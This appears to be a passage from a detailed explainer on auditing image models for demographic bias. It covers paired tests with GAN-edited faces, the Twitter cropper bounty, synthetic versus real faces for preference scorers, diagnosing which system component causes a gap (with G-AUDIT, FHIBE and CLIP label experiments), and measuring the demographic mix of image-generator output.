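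Pairing therefore makes a test much more precise. If scores have a standard deviation σ and the two versions of a face have a correlation *r*, the differences have a standard deviation of

σ × √(2(1 − *r*))

With σ at 10 and *r* at 0.95, the standard deviation of the paired differences is about 3.2 points. A paired test with 100 faces has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.6 points. Comparing 100 light-skinned people with 100 different dark-skinned people would give a margin of about 2.8 points. The team would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to match the paired test.

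A large effect is a fault only if the attribute should be irrelevant to the task. A smile detector has to react to the shape of the mouth, but it shouldn't react to a beard.

A small average effect is harder to interpret, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If an edit raises the scores of half the faces by 5 points and lowers the other half by 5, the average is zero, so Denton and colleagues aren't quite right that the average will be near zero only if the model is blind to the edit. A team should also look at the individual differences and at how often the edit changes what users see. For a cropper, the team could place each version of a face beside the same second person and count how often the edit moves the crop from one person to the other.

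### Making the edit and checking it

Editing real photos by hand is slow. Researchers in an earlier study did so to change skin colour but, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues, considered the method too laborious for attributes such as hair length. Most later tests use a generative adversarial network (GAN). One part of a GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a face, and a second part classifies pictures as generated or real. Training improves the first part until its faces look real.

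Similar lists of numbers produce similar faces, which makes editing possible. The team generates many faces, labels them for an attribute such as skin tone, and fits a simple statistical model that predicts the label from the numbers. That model gives a direction in which to change the numbers, and the further the team moves them in that direction, the darker the skin becomes. To edit a real photo, the team first uses another network to estimate which numbers would generate it.

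Balakrishnan and colleagues extended this to several attributes at once. They produced grids of faces called transects. In one, hair gets longer along one side and skin gets darker along the other, so an auditor can see whether the two attributes have a combined effect.

The edit often changes more than the team intended, because a GAN learns which features go together in its training photos. If most older people in those photos wear glasses, making a face older may also add glasses. Denton and colleagues used celebrity photos in which smiling was correlated with several other attributes. They balanced the number of smiling faces when they calculated each direction, so that editing a face's age, for example, would not also add a smile.

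People then have to check the results, most simply by rating every attribute in one picture at a time without being told what the team changed. After a skin tone edit, the skin tone ratings should change and the ratings for age, gender and expression should stay the same. The team can discard faces that fail, or use the ratings to adjust for unwanted changes. Balakrishnan and colleagues also had people label the faces used to calculate the directions, because a classifier would have passed its own biases on to the edits.

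### Kulynych's test of Twitter's cropper

Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student at the Swiss university EPFL, tested Twitter's cropper on edited faces in August 2021 and won the company's bias bounty. Screenshot Media's *Twitter's image cropping algorithm favours "slim, beautiful and light-skinned faces"* reports that he generated the faces with StyleGAN2. Balakrishnan and colleagues used the same GAN.

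Kulynych reversed the procedure above. He looked for small changes to each face that would raise its highest saliency score, then recorded how the face had changed. ZDNet's *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms* reports that in 37 percent of cases, the score rose when the skin became lighter, warmer, more saturated or higher in contrast. In a quarter of cases, it rose when the features became more stereotypically feminine. It rose in 18 percent of cases when the face became younger, and in another 18 percent when it became slimmer.

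These percentages are easy to misread. The 37 percent reported by Sims (2021) in *Twitter's image crop algorithm prefers younger, lighter, more feminine faces, study finds* is how often one kind of change appeared among the changes that raised the score, and it covers more than lightness. Sims describes it as the share of cases in which the algorithm preferred lighter skin, which could wrongly suggest that it preferred darker skin in the other 63 percent.

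Kulynych's entry doesn't give a separate effect for each attribute. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* quotes Kulynych's conclusion that saliency rose through "a combination of changes", including lighter or warmer skin and often a younger, slimmer and more feminine appearance. If a face became both lighter and younger, the test can't show which change raised its saliency.

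According to Sims, Kulynych acknowledged other limits: the backgrounds varied and might have affected the scores, his method couldn't find every feature the model favoured, and he alone had judged what looked feminine or young. He told ZDNet that finishing the work in a week left room for false positives. In The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), he says there was "not enough time for rigor" but accepts this in order to find harms early.

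Even so, his entry raised a face's score by altering that same face, so differences between photos of different people can't explain the result, as they could in the WikiCeleb comparison. It also drew attention to age and weight, which Twitter's own audit hadn't tested.

The auditors' contrast hypothesis remains open, because lighter skin and higher contrast fall into the same category. Testing every skin tone against every background could separate the two. If darkening a face lowered its score by 6 points on a black background but raised it by 5 on a white one, the model would be responding to how much the face stands out. If the score fell by 6 points on both backgrounds, contrast with the background couldn't be the reason.

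### Testing face matchers with faces that belong to nobody

A face matcher is harder to test with generated faces, because the correct answer depends on who is in each picture and a generated face doesn't belong to a real person. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) used human judgements as the correct answers instead.

The researchers started with 1,000 random faces from a GAN called EG3D. An annotator chose 300 that still looked realistic after editing and matched the intended race and gender, and a program cut these to 100 with varied face shapes. From each face, the researchers made six versions, a woman and a man of each apparent race (white, Black and East Asian). They then changed the pose, lighting, age or expression of each version in steps, one attribute at a time. This produced 17 images per version and 10,200 in all. They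 also replaced everything outside the head with plain white so that backgrounds couldn't affect the result.

Liang and colleagues arranged the images into 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender. Nine people judged each pair on a five-step scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five. They counted a pair as a match if its average was 0.3 or less, on a scale where 0 means the same person and 1 means different people.

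This check matters because ageing a face could also make it look like a different person, and a matcher would then be right to reject the pair. If the generator did this more often to Black faces, the matcher would seem biased because of a fault in the test pictures. The annotators' answers did not differ significantly between the race and gender groups, which makes that explanation less likely. Annotators also rated how artificial each face looked, and the researchers removed the most artificial ones, leaving 11,682 same-person pairs and 35,406 different-person pairs. The study used 555,000 human judgements in total.

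Liang and colleagues tested three public research models, and all three made the fewest errors on white faces. The other results depended on the model and on what changed between the two pictures:

| Change between the pictures | Main result |
|---|---|
| Pose | All three models had racial gaps, and one did much worse on Black women |
| Lighting | Groups were fairly similar, but one model did worse on Black and East Asian women |
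| Expression | All three models did best on white men |
| Age | All three models did worst on Black men |

Every group went through the same changes of pose and lighting, so these gaps can't come from one group having more photos taken in the dark, for example. This is an advantage over photos from the web, which a team can never match across groups in every respect.

The study has weaknesses in its use of human annotators and a face generator. People recognise faces from their own group more easily, and the researchers couldn't ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world. Annotators may also have relied on hairstyles, which often stayed the same between two versions of a face, although removing the hair gave similar results. Liang and colleagues used a classifier to label the race and gender of the 100,000 faces that set the direction of their edits, a shortcut that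 Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided. People checked the edited faces afterwards, but they couldn't check how faithfully the GAN represents real Black or East Asian faces. If it represents them poorly, a matcher might do worse on a group's generated faces than on its photos.

### Real photos against generated faces

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, August 2026) compared the two kinds of picture directly. It audited four preference scorers, models that predict how much people will like a picture. Developers use these scorers to filter training images and to choose the best of several generated pictures, so a scorer that favoured one skin tone could affect who appears in both.

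Xu used 210 real faces from FairFace and 54 pictures from the image generator SDXL. Xu made six edited versions of each picture, with the skin 5, 10 or 15 points lighter or darker in L\*, the lightness value. The edit blended in at the borders of the skin and left the rest of the picture unchanged. With the originals, this gave 1,470 real and 378 generated test images.

Auditors can separate a response to skin tone from a response to image fidelity, meaning how close a picture is to its unedited state, by both lightening and darkening the skin. A scorer biased toward lighter skin will give a higher score when the skin is lightened and a lower one when it is darkened. A scorer that responds to fidelity will give a lower score both times, so a graph of its scores will peak at the original picture. An auditor who only darkened the skin would see a drop with either scorer and might report that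 the second is biased against dark skin, while one who only lightened it could report that the same scorer is biased against light skin.

Xu summarised each curve with two numbers. The fidelity index is the size of the penalty for moving away from the original in either direction. The asymmetry is the remaining preference for one direction, which is positive for lighter skin and negative for darker skin.

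LAION-Aesthetics, a scorer that its developers used to filter the training data of the image generator Stable Diffusion, showed opposite skin-tone preferences on generated and real faces. On generated faces, the asymmetry was −0.211, a clear preference for darker skin, and there was no fidelity penalty. On real faces, the asymmetry was +0.032, a slight preference for lighter skin, but the fidelity index was larger, at +0.074, so the scorer mainly marked down any change to the photo.

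Xu also had a scorer pick the best of four pictures, and compared the skin tone of the winners with that of a random choice. The table shows the difference in degrees of the individual typology angle (ITA), where a negative number means the winners had darker skin. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Scorer | Asymmetry, generated faces | Asymmetry, real faces | Shift in winners, generated | Shift in winners, real |
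|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.211\* | +0.032\* | −26.1°\* | +0.2° |
| PickScore | −0.051 | −0.008 | −5.2°\* | −3.2°\* |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027\* | +0.0022\* | −14.3°\* | +4.3°\* |
| ImageReward | +0.014 | +0.016 | −0.2° | −1.3° |

A team with only generated faces would have concluded that LAION-Aesthetics strongly favours dark skin and that picking winners makes this much worse. On real faces, it would have found almost no shift. Using only generated faces, the team would also have got the direction wrong for HPSv2 and overstated the size of the effect for PickScore, though it would have got that direction right. Xu concludes that effects on synthetic faces don't reliably transfer to real ones.

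Xu calls HPSv2 practically insensitive to skin lightness because its numbers are much smaller than the other scorers'. That comparison is doubtful, since each scorer has its own scale and a small difference in score can decide which picture wins. The shift in winners is measured in the same unit for every scorer, and HPSv2 had the largest shift on real faces.

To check whether the penalty was specific to skin, Xu applied the same lightness shift to everything except the skin. The LAION-Aesthetics penalty was 81 percent as large as for the skin edit (confidence interval 54 to 119 percent), and the PickScore penalty was 122 percent as large (91 to 162 percent). Both intervals include 100 percent, so the results are consistent with these scorers reacting to editing in general. But the LAION-Aesthetics interval is wide enough that the penalty could still be nearly twice as large for skin as for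 the rest of the image.

Results for other edits varied by scorer. LAION-Aesthetics lowered its scores about six times as much for blur as for a change in skin lightness. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures, and ImageReward to pictures with shifted colours. HPSv2 did not lower its scores for any of the edits. The fidelity explanation therefore holds for at most two of the four scorers.

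It's less clear why the generated faces gave such different results. Xu attributes this to SDXL changing the lighting and composition along with skin tone. That can explain differences between separate generated pictures, but the preference for darker skin also appeared when Xu edited the skin within one picture, where the lighting and composition stay fixed. Perhaps SDXL's faces start out too bright, so darkening them makes them look more like photos. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason for caution about Kulynych's entry and the face matcher study, since both relied entirely on generated faces.

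Xu then tried the same approach on body width, but it didn't work because squeezing or stretching a person's torso also distorts the picture. Scores fell as the distortion grew (a correlation of −0.40) but had almost no relation to body width (+0.004). An auditor who didn't measure distortion could have mistaken its effect for a weight bias and reported it as one.

Xu sets three conditions for testing an attribute by editing pixels. The edit must not change the composition, it must be reversible without visible damage, and the team must be able to reliably measure how much the attribute changed. In Xu's test, skin lightness met all three conditions and body width met none.

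### Can anyone edit race or gender?

Even a perfect edit of skin lightness doesn't change a person's race. Denton and colleagues cite critics who argue that such tests misrepresent how race works in society by treating a social group as a variable that could change by itself. An image doesn't contain a person's ancestry or how other people treat them. A team that says it has edited race has changed whichever features its annotators or classifier associate with a group. In the face matcher study, these features included skin, face shape and hair, which changed together, so the study can't show which of them caused the errors.

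Denton and colleagues refused to edit gender for similar reasons. Their celebrity dataset labels everyone as male or not male, and the celebrities in it show a narrow range of ways to look like a woman or a man. Editing gender based on those labels would change several stereotyped features at once, and publishing the result could reinforce the idea that women and men ought to look that way. They answer critics by editing only visible features, such as beards, which are more common among men but don't make a person a man.

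Changing one attribute at a time is often enough to find a fault. If a cropping model's score drops whenever the same face gets darker, the model is responding to skin colour. Engineers can then look for the reason and repeat the test after a repair, without needing a theory of race.

However, a model that passes the narrow test may still treat groups unequally. Suppose that darkening the skin has no effect, but the cropper still keeps the white person in 57 percent of real photos that show a white person and a Black person. Hair, face shape, clothing or lighting may be responsible. Xu makes a similar distinction about the preference scorers. Another 2026 audit, by Abdel Magid and colleagues, varied people's whole racial appearance and found that HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest. Xu's results don't contradict this, because changing skin lightness doesn't alter hair texture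 or facial features.

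## Finding which part of the system causes the gap

A controlled edit can show that a cropper scores a face lower when the skin is darker, but not which part of the system causes the drop. To find out, the team changes one part of the system at a time and measures the gap again on the same test images.

| Part | Test | Result that implicates it | Result that clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image capture and preprocessing | Compare groups on photos with similar light, sharpness and size, then change or skip each preprocessing step | The gap shrinks | The gap stays the same |
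| Training images | Retrain with extra images of the group that does worse, and separately with as many random extra images | The first model has a clearly smaller gap than the second | Both models have the same gap |
| Training labels | Have new annotators relabel the training images without seeing the old labels, then retrain | The gap shrinks | The gap stays the same |
| Permitted answers | Add, remove or reword an answer | The gap changes sharply | The gap is the same with every list |
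| Compression | Run the full-size model and the compressed model on the same images | The compressed model has a larger gap | Both models have the same gap |
| Threshold | Count each group's errors at many thresholds | The gap nearly disappears at another usable threshold | The gap is similar at all of them |
| Decision rule | Keep the scores and change the rule | The gap shrinks | The gap stays the same |

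The table lists the parts in the order they take effect, but a team can start with the tests for compression, threshold and decision rule, which take less work because they need no retraining.

A team can rule out a part of the system only if its test is precise enough. If the gap falls from 5 points to 4 and the margin of error is 3, the team has learned very little. Retraining adds more noise, because two models trained on identical data from different random starting values can have different gaps. If five such models have gaps between 3 and 6 points, a fall from 5 to 4 after a change in the training data could be due to the starting values alone. The team should therefore train several models with the change and several without it, then compare the average gaps.

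Several parts of the system can also contribute to the gap. A training set might produce a small difference in scores between groups, which a threshold then turns into a large difference in errors. Changing either the training set or the threshold would then shrink the gap.

### The photos or the model

Running a second model on the same photos is a quick way to check whether the photos cause the gap. Xiang and colleagues ran two face detectors, MTCNN and RetinaFace, on FHIBE, Sony's consent-based test set. They scored both by average recall, the share of faces a detector finds, averaged over ten standards for how closely its box must fit the face. MTCNN scored 0.63 for people with the darkest of the six skin tones and 0.72 for people with the second lightest. RetinaFace scored 0.79 or 0.80 for every skin tone.

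The photos of dark-skinned people therefore contain enough information for a detector to find their faces, so poor photos alone can't explain MTCNN's gap. The photos could still be harder in some way that affects only MTCNN. The two detectors also have different designs and were trained on different photo collections, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

### Training images and training labels

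Adding training images doesn't always close a gap between groups, although people usually suspect that a model does worse on a group because the training data has too few images of it. In *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024) found that larger training sets made face recognition more accurate for every style of facial hair, but the differences between styles persisted at every set size. They warn that such differences can be mistaken for a demographic gap, because beards and moustaches are more common in some groups than in others.

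Wrong training labels are harder to spot, because the test labels may contain the same mistakes. Suppose annotators label 10 percent of women with neutral expressions "smiling" but only 2 percent of men with neutral expressions. A smile detector trained on these labels will learn to do the same. If the same annotators also label the test set, the detector will agree with them and appear accurate for both groups. The test in the table therefore needs new annotators, who should also label the test images.

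### A tool for finding misleading cues

Even a training set with enough images and correct labels can contain a misleading cue. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin cancer dataset with photos from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic's photos often included a ruler, which doctors use to track a tumour's growth. A model trained on these photos can learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer, and it will then make mistakes on a patient's smartphone photo.

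Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool called G-AUDIT to find such cues before anyone trains a model. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the study's publication in July 2026. An earlier version of the study, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), gives the full method. G-AUDIT calculates two numbers for every recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of the photo.

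Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the correct answer. If *A* is the attribute and *Y* the answer, it is their mutual information,

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer and H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose each of two clinics supplies half the photos, and 80 percent of one clinic's photos show cancer but only 20 percent of the other's. Without knowing the clinic, the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing the clinic lowers it to 0.72 bits, so the clinic's utility is 0.28. (Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the figure for chance and for the number of categories.)

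Detectability measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the image alone. The researchers train a small network to do this, test it on images it hasn't seen, and calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. Where the disease changes the image, they train separate networks on diseased and healthy images, because a single network could predict the clinic just by recognising cancer.

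An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both numbers are high, because a model can't use a cue it can't detect and gains nothing from a cue unrelated to the answer. Drenkow and colleagues tried the method on a public collection of 25,331 skin photos, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
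| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three strongest candidates are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic, and they are unrelated to the patient. The researchers had resized and cropped every photo to the same dimensions, but the network could still detect each photo's original size. Preprocessing that seems to remove a cue may therefore leave traces of it.

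In the simplest case, with two equally common answers and a two-valued cue, a utility of 0.05 means that the cue alone gives the right answer about 63 percent of the time instead of 50. To estimate how much harm this could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the photos, made it as informative as the real attributes, and trained a model on the marked photos. They then tested the model on photos in which the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, fell by about 0.2.

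That drop is roughly the worst case, because the artificial mark was perfectly visible and, in practice, a cue is rarely misleading every time. The best evidence that the method works comes from its forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), which added artificial cues of different strengths to medical images and trained hundreds of models on them. The method reliably identified the cues that biased the models, even nearly invisible ones.

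G-AUDIT produces hypotheses about a dataset and doesn't test any deployed model. It can't distinguish a misleading cue from a useful one, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether a model should be using an attribute such as age. It also examines only recorded attributes, so it would flag the rulers only if the dataset included a label for them or a related attribute, such as the clinic. The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour gave no information about which lesions in this collection were malignant. A model could still do worse on dark skin because it was trained on too few examples.

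The Jerusalem Post reports that the tool may be adapted for use outside healthcare. A team that runs an age check could do the same calculation on its training photos, with "under 18" as the answer and phone type as one of the attributes.

### The list of permitted answers

Some classifiers choose from a list of phrases that the user writes. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, compares a picture with every phrase on the list and returns the closest one, even if none fits.

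*Evaluating CLIP* (2021), by Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues at OpenAI, shows how much the list of labels can matter. They ran the company's model on 10,000 faces from FairFace. Their list had a label for each combination of FairFace's seven racial groups and two genders, plus four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP gave 4.9 percent of the people a non-human label. The rate was about 14 percent for Black people and below 8 percent for every other racial group. CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5 percent of men and 9.8 percent of women.

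Children and teenagers received these labels especially often, and no label on the list clearly fit them. The researchers added the label "child" and ran the same model on the same pictures again.

| Age | Non-human or crime-related label, original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10 to 19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20 to 29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |

Most of the gap between young children and adults therefore came from the list of labels. The results for adults barely changed, so the missing "child" label can't explain them. Deleting the seven harmful labels would have brought all these rates to zero, but it wouldn't have changed what CLIP had learned, and the same associations could reappear with another list.

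Later audits found other biased associations. Xiang and colleagues tested CLIP on FHIBE with 16 descriptions, some of which didn't specify gender. CLIP chose a description that didn't specify gender for 69 percent of people who use "he" and 38 percent of people who use "she". The researchers interpret this as CLIP treating men as the default. CLIP was also more likely to link people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes, and people of African or Asian ancestry with rural ones.

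Those links could have come from the backgrounds, so the researchers blacked out the people and ran CLIP again. This time it was better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones. The presence of a person had apparently made CLIP more likely to choose "outdoor", especially if the person was of African ancestry. A team can use the same test on any image model to separate a person's influence from that of the surroundings.

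BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, produced harmful answers even though it has no fixed list of answers to choose from. When asked for a person's occupation, it sometimes output "prostitute" or "drug dealer", and these stereotypes varied with the person's pronouns and ancestry. When asked what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he".

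These rates don't show how often ordinary users would see such answers. The question about crimes assumes that a crime took place, and Xiang and colleagues chose the wordings that BLIP-2 answered most often. The original CLIP and BLIP-2 are also several generations old, so a team would have to rerun the tests on the model it uses.

### Compression

Companies often compress a model to make it faster, and the loss of accuracy can fall mainly on a small group. Suppose a full-size model fails on 4 percent of images from group A and 5 percent from group B, and the compressed version fails on 4.5 and 9 percent. If group A makes up 95 percent of the test images, the overall failure rate rises only from about 4.1 to 4.7 percent. Engineers who look only at the overall rate may accept the compressed model, although the gap between the groups has grown from 1 point to 4.5.

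Twitter's cropper was a compressed copy of larger networks, so the company could have tested whether compression caused the gap by running those networks on the WikiCeleb pairs. If the larger networks had also favoured white women over Black women in 57 percent of pairs, compression would not have been the cause. A result close to 50 percent would have suggested that it was.

### The threshold and the decision rule

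A threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in errors. Suppose a face matcher's scores for pairs of different people follow a normal distribution in two groups. The spread is the same in both, but the scores in group B are 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. Engineers set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of different-person pairs in group A count as a match. This puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above group A's average but only 2.79 above group B's. Group B's false match rate is then

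1 − Φ(3.09 − 0.3) ≈ 0.0026

or 0.26 percent, where Φ again gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Other thresholds give different pictures of the same difference in scores.

| False match rate, group A | False match rate, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 2.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.0037% | 3.7 |

As the threshold gets stricter, the ratio between the two groups' rates grows while the difference in percentage points shrinks. No threshold makes the rates equal, so the team also has to find out why group B's scores are higher. In experiments on the gender gap in face matching, researchers found that women's faces differ less from one another than men's do, which makes two women easier to confuse.

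Facial hair can shift the scores in a similar way. When researchers chose the threshold based on the facial hair in each pair of photos, the ratio of the highest to the lowest false match rate across facial hair styles fell from 10.7 to 1.8 for African Americans and from 25.9 to 1.3 for white people. Most of those differences had come from applying one threshold to scores that weren't comparable.

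The decision rule is usually the easiest part to test, because the team can save the model's scores and apply a different rule to them. For an image cropper, for example, the team could sample the crop point based on the scores instead of always choosing the highest-scoring point.

### Predicting the model's errors

The tests so far require the team to have a possible cause in mind. If the test images have detailed labels, the team can look for one by building a second, simpler model that predicts which images the first will get wrong. This model uses the demographic attributes along with others such as pose, lighting and hairstyle, and the team checks whether the gap between groups shrinks when it adds another attribute.

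Suppose a person detector misses 3 percent of people in group A and 6 percent in group B. It misses 2 percent of people whose whole body is visible and 12 percent of those who are partly hidden, whichever group they belong to. In group A, 10 percent of people are partly hidden, and in group B, 40 percent. A regression with only the group as a predictor gives

failure rate = 3 + 3 × (group B)

where the bracket equals 1 for people in group B and 0 for everyone else. With visibility included, the result is

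failure rate = 2 + 10 × (partly hidden) + 0 × (group B)

The group effect has fallen from 3 points to 0, so the difference in visibility accounts for the whole gap. If the effect had fallen only to 2 points, most of the gap would still need another explanation.

Regression works well when the effects of different attributes simply add together, but it misses effects that depend on a combination of attributes unless the team specifies that combination. A decision tree finds these combinations automatically. It splits the images by whichever attribute best separates high scores from low ones, then splits each group again. For example, it might first separate fully visible people from partly hidden ones, then split only the partly hidden group into people lying down and people standing.

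Xiang and colleagues started with a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on different samples, because a single tree can change a lot when a few images change. They used the forest to rank the attributes by how well each predicted a model's score on each image. They then built one tree from the most useful attributes, usually six, to see whether each raised or lowered the score. They resampled the data 5,000 times to estimate the uncertainty of differences between groups.

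### What FHIBE revealed about existing models

FHIBE has the labels this kind of diagnosis needs, and Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) recommends it to developers for finding bias before they release a model. Xiang and colleagues used it to test existing models on eight tasks. Across the tasks, people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry were more often in the groups with the best results, while people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often in those with the worst.

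There were many exceptions. RetinaFace did worst on one group of men of African ancestry, while MTCNN did worst on a group of men of European ancestry and best on a group of women of African ancestry. So a cause found in one model may not apply to another, even if both do the same task.

In four cases, the researchers traced a gap to a more specific attribute.

| Task | Model | Gap | Attribute linked to it |
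|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faces | RetinaFace | 0.81 for "she", 0.79 for "he" | No visible hair |
| Outlining parts of a face | DML CSR | 0.83 for ages 18 to 29, 0.79 for 60 and over | Grey or white facial hair |
| Finding people | Faster R-CNN | 0.92 for the darkest skin, 0.88 for the lightest | How much of the body is visible |
| Matching faces | ArcFace, CurricularFace and FaceNet | Lower accuracy for "she" | More varied hairstyles |

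(The scores for finding faces and people are average recall. The score for outlining parts of a face measures how well the model's outlines overlap with those drawn by people.)

In the first result, people had no visible hair for two different reasons. Among people who use "he", it was often because they were bald, which made it hard for RetinaFace to find the edge of the face. Having no visible hair was rarer among people who use "she", and usually meant they were wearing close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear. A regression with one variable for "no visible hair" would have estimated the same effect for both groups. The researchers found the difference by taking headwear into account and looking at the pictures.

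When finding people, Faster R-CNN did better on darker skin in FHIBE but slightly better on lighter skin in Meta's FACET, where it scored 0.81 for the lightest tone and 0.79 for the darkest. The analysis explained this contradiction by linking the model's performance to the number of visible body points, such as elbows and knees. Among FHIBE images with many visible points, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between skin tones. This suggests that the gap came mainly from people who were partly hidden, although any remaining gap would be harder to detect in the smaller set of images with many visible points.

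To test face matching, Xiang and colleagues compared all 15,474 pairs of photos of the same person, along with about 4.9 million pairs of different people with the same pronouns and similar skin colour. All three matchers were less accurate for people who use "she", whose hairstyles varied more. This variation could plausibly cause missed matches, for example when a woman wears her hair up in one photo and down in the other. If so, developers could make the matcher less sensitive to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more photos of women.

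### Why a link is not proof of cause

Xiang and colleagues did not change anyone's hair, so something that varies with hairstyle may be responsible. A woman who changes her hairstyle between two photos may also have changed her make-up, and earlier experiments found that make-up lowers the scores of women's same-person pairs. The photos may also be years apart. If a regression includes hairstyle but not make-up or the time between photos, the estimated effect of hairstyle will include the effects of the other two.

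A separate, earlier study of two face matchers also suggests that hair contributes to the gender gap. The gap largely disappeared when researchers chose test photos in which hairstyles left women's and men's faces equally visible. One of the matchers was trained on equal numbers of women and men, so a shortage of women in the training data couldn't explain its gap. But that study concerned hair that covers the face, whereas FHIBE's result concerns hair that changes from photo to photo, and a matcher could be sensitive to one and not the other. To test the effect of changing hair, a team could photograph the same women on the same day with their hair up and down, or edit only the hair in a photo.

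FHIBE also has so many labels that some will correlate with a model's errors by chance. A method that picks the six best predictors will tend to pick those, so the team needs to retest the link on new images.

The way a team selects its images can create a false link or hide a real gap. Suppose a face detector misses dark-skinned people in dim photos, and the team tests an age check only on the faces the detector found. The dark-skinned people in the test will then have better lighting, on average, than the light-skinned people. The age check may look equally accurate for both groups, even if it does worse on dark-skinned people in the same light. Drenkow and colleagues give a medical example of a false link. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in the whole population.

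### Automatic searches for groups on which a model fails

A team can also let software search for combinations of attributes that go with failure. Xiang and colleagues did this with association rule mining, a technique that shops use to find products people buy together. The software first finds sets of attribute values that often occur together, such as grey facial hair and light from the side. It then keeps the sets in which the model does unusually badly. A common measure is

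lift = failure rate in the set / failure rate in all images

If a model fails on 8 percent of all images and on 24 percent of those with grey facial hair and side lighting, the lift is 3. The researchers found the problem with grey and white facial hair through this kind of search, then compared the model's errors across hair colours to confirm it.

Such searches also produce many chance results, since even thirty yes-or-no attributes form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. The software limits the number of combinations by ignoring rare ones, but this can exclude the smallest subgroups. With a minimum of 100 images, for instance, a search of FHIBE would skip well over half of its combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone.

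Rule mining can only find patterns in attributes that someone has labelled. Without labels, a team can use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network produces to represent each image. Similar images have similar numbers, so software can sort the images into clusters and report the clusters with the most errors. A person then looks at each of these clusters to work out what its images have in common, such as people wearing hats, though there might be no pattern that anyone can name.

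*ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for medical images, searches embeddings for misleading cues rather than for groups on which the model fails. It combines several detection methods because any one of them can be wrong. Its developers tested 12 methods on artificial data in which they controlled the strength of the cue. When there was no cue, three methods still reported one, but seven or more never did so together. Five methods detected a weak cue of strength 0.2, seven or eight detected one of 0.5, and eight detected cues of 0.8 and above. A team that acts only when seven methods agree would therefore avoid false alarms in this test but miss the weak cue.

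A cue that appears in the embeddings may have no effect on the model's answers. In one set of 1,491 chest X-rays, the embeddings separated women from men almost completely. A model built on them could still diagnose disease without using sex. To find out, the team would have to change the cue and see whether the diagnosis changes.

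## Auditing models that generate images

An image generator draws people who don't exist, so a team can't label a test set in advance. Instead, the team uses a list of prompts as the test set, has the model draw many pictures for each prompt, labels the people in them by appearance, and compares the mix with a target.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) has results from such a test. The company compared DALL·E 3 with its newer 4o image generation, using prompts that left gender and race open, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". It sampled each prompt 20 times. These are the results for pictures of one person:

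| | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced both women and men | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Entropy measures how evenly the pictures divide between groups. If *p* is the share of men, it is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

which is 0 if everyone is the same gender and 1 for an even split. A split of 79 to 21 has an entropy of 0.74, far above the 0.27 in the table. OpenAI apparently calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged, which would mean that most single prompts were much more one-sided than the total. In fact, 54 percent of the prompts produced only one gender in all 20 samples. A team should therefore look at each prompt separately, because a generator that drew only male engineers and only female nurses could have a perfectly even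 total.

The share of prompts that produced both genders depends on how many pictures the team generates for each prompt. If a generator shows a woman 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one woman is 64 percent in 20 pictures and over 99 percent in 100. More pictures also reduce the margin of error. For a share near 50 percent, it is about 22 percentage points with 20 pictures, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400.

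### What mix to aim for

If a generator draws 100 pictures for the prompt "a lawyer" and 5 show a Black person, whether that result is biased depends on the target proportion the audit uses for comparison.

| Target | Black lawyers expected in 100 pictures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
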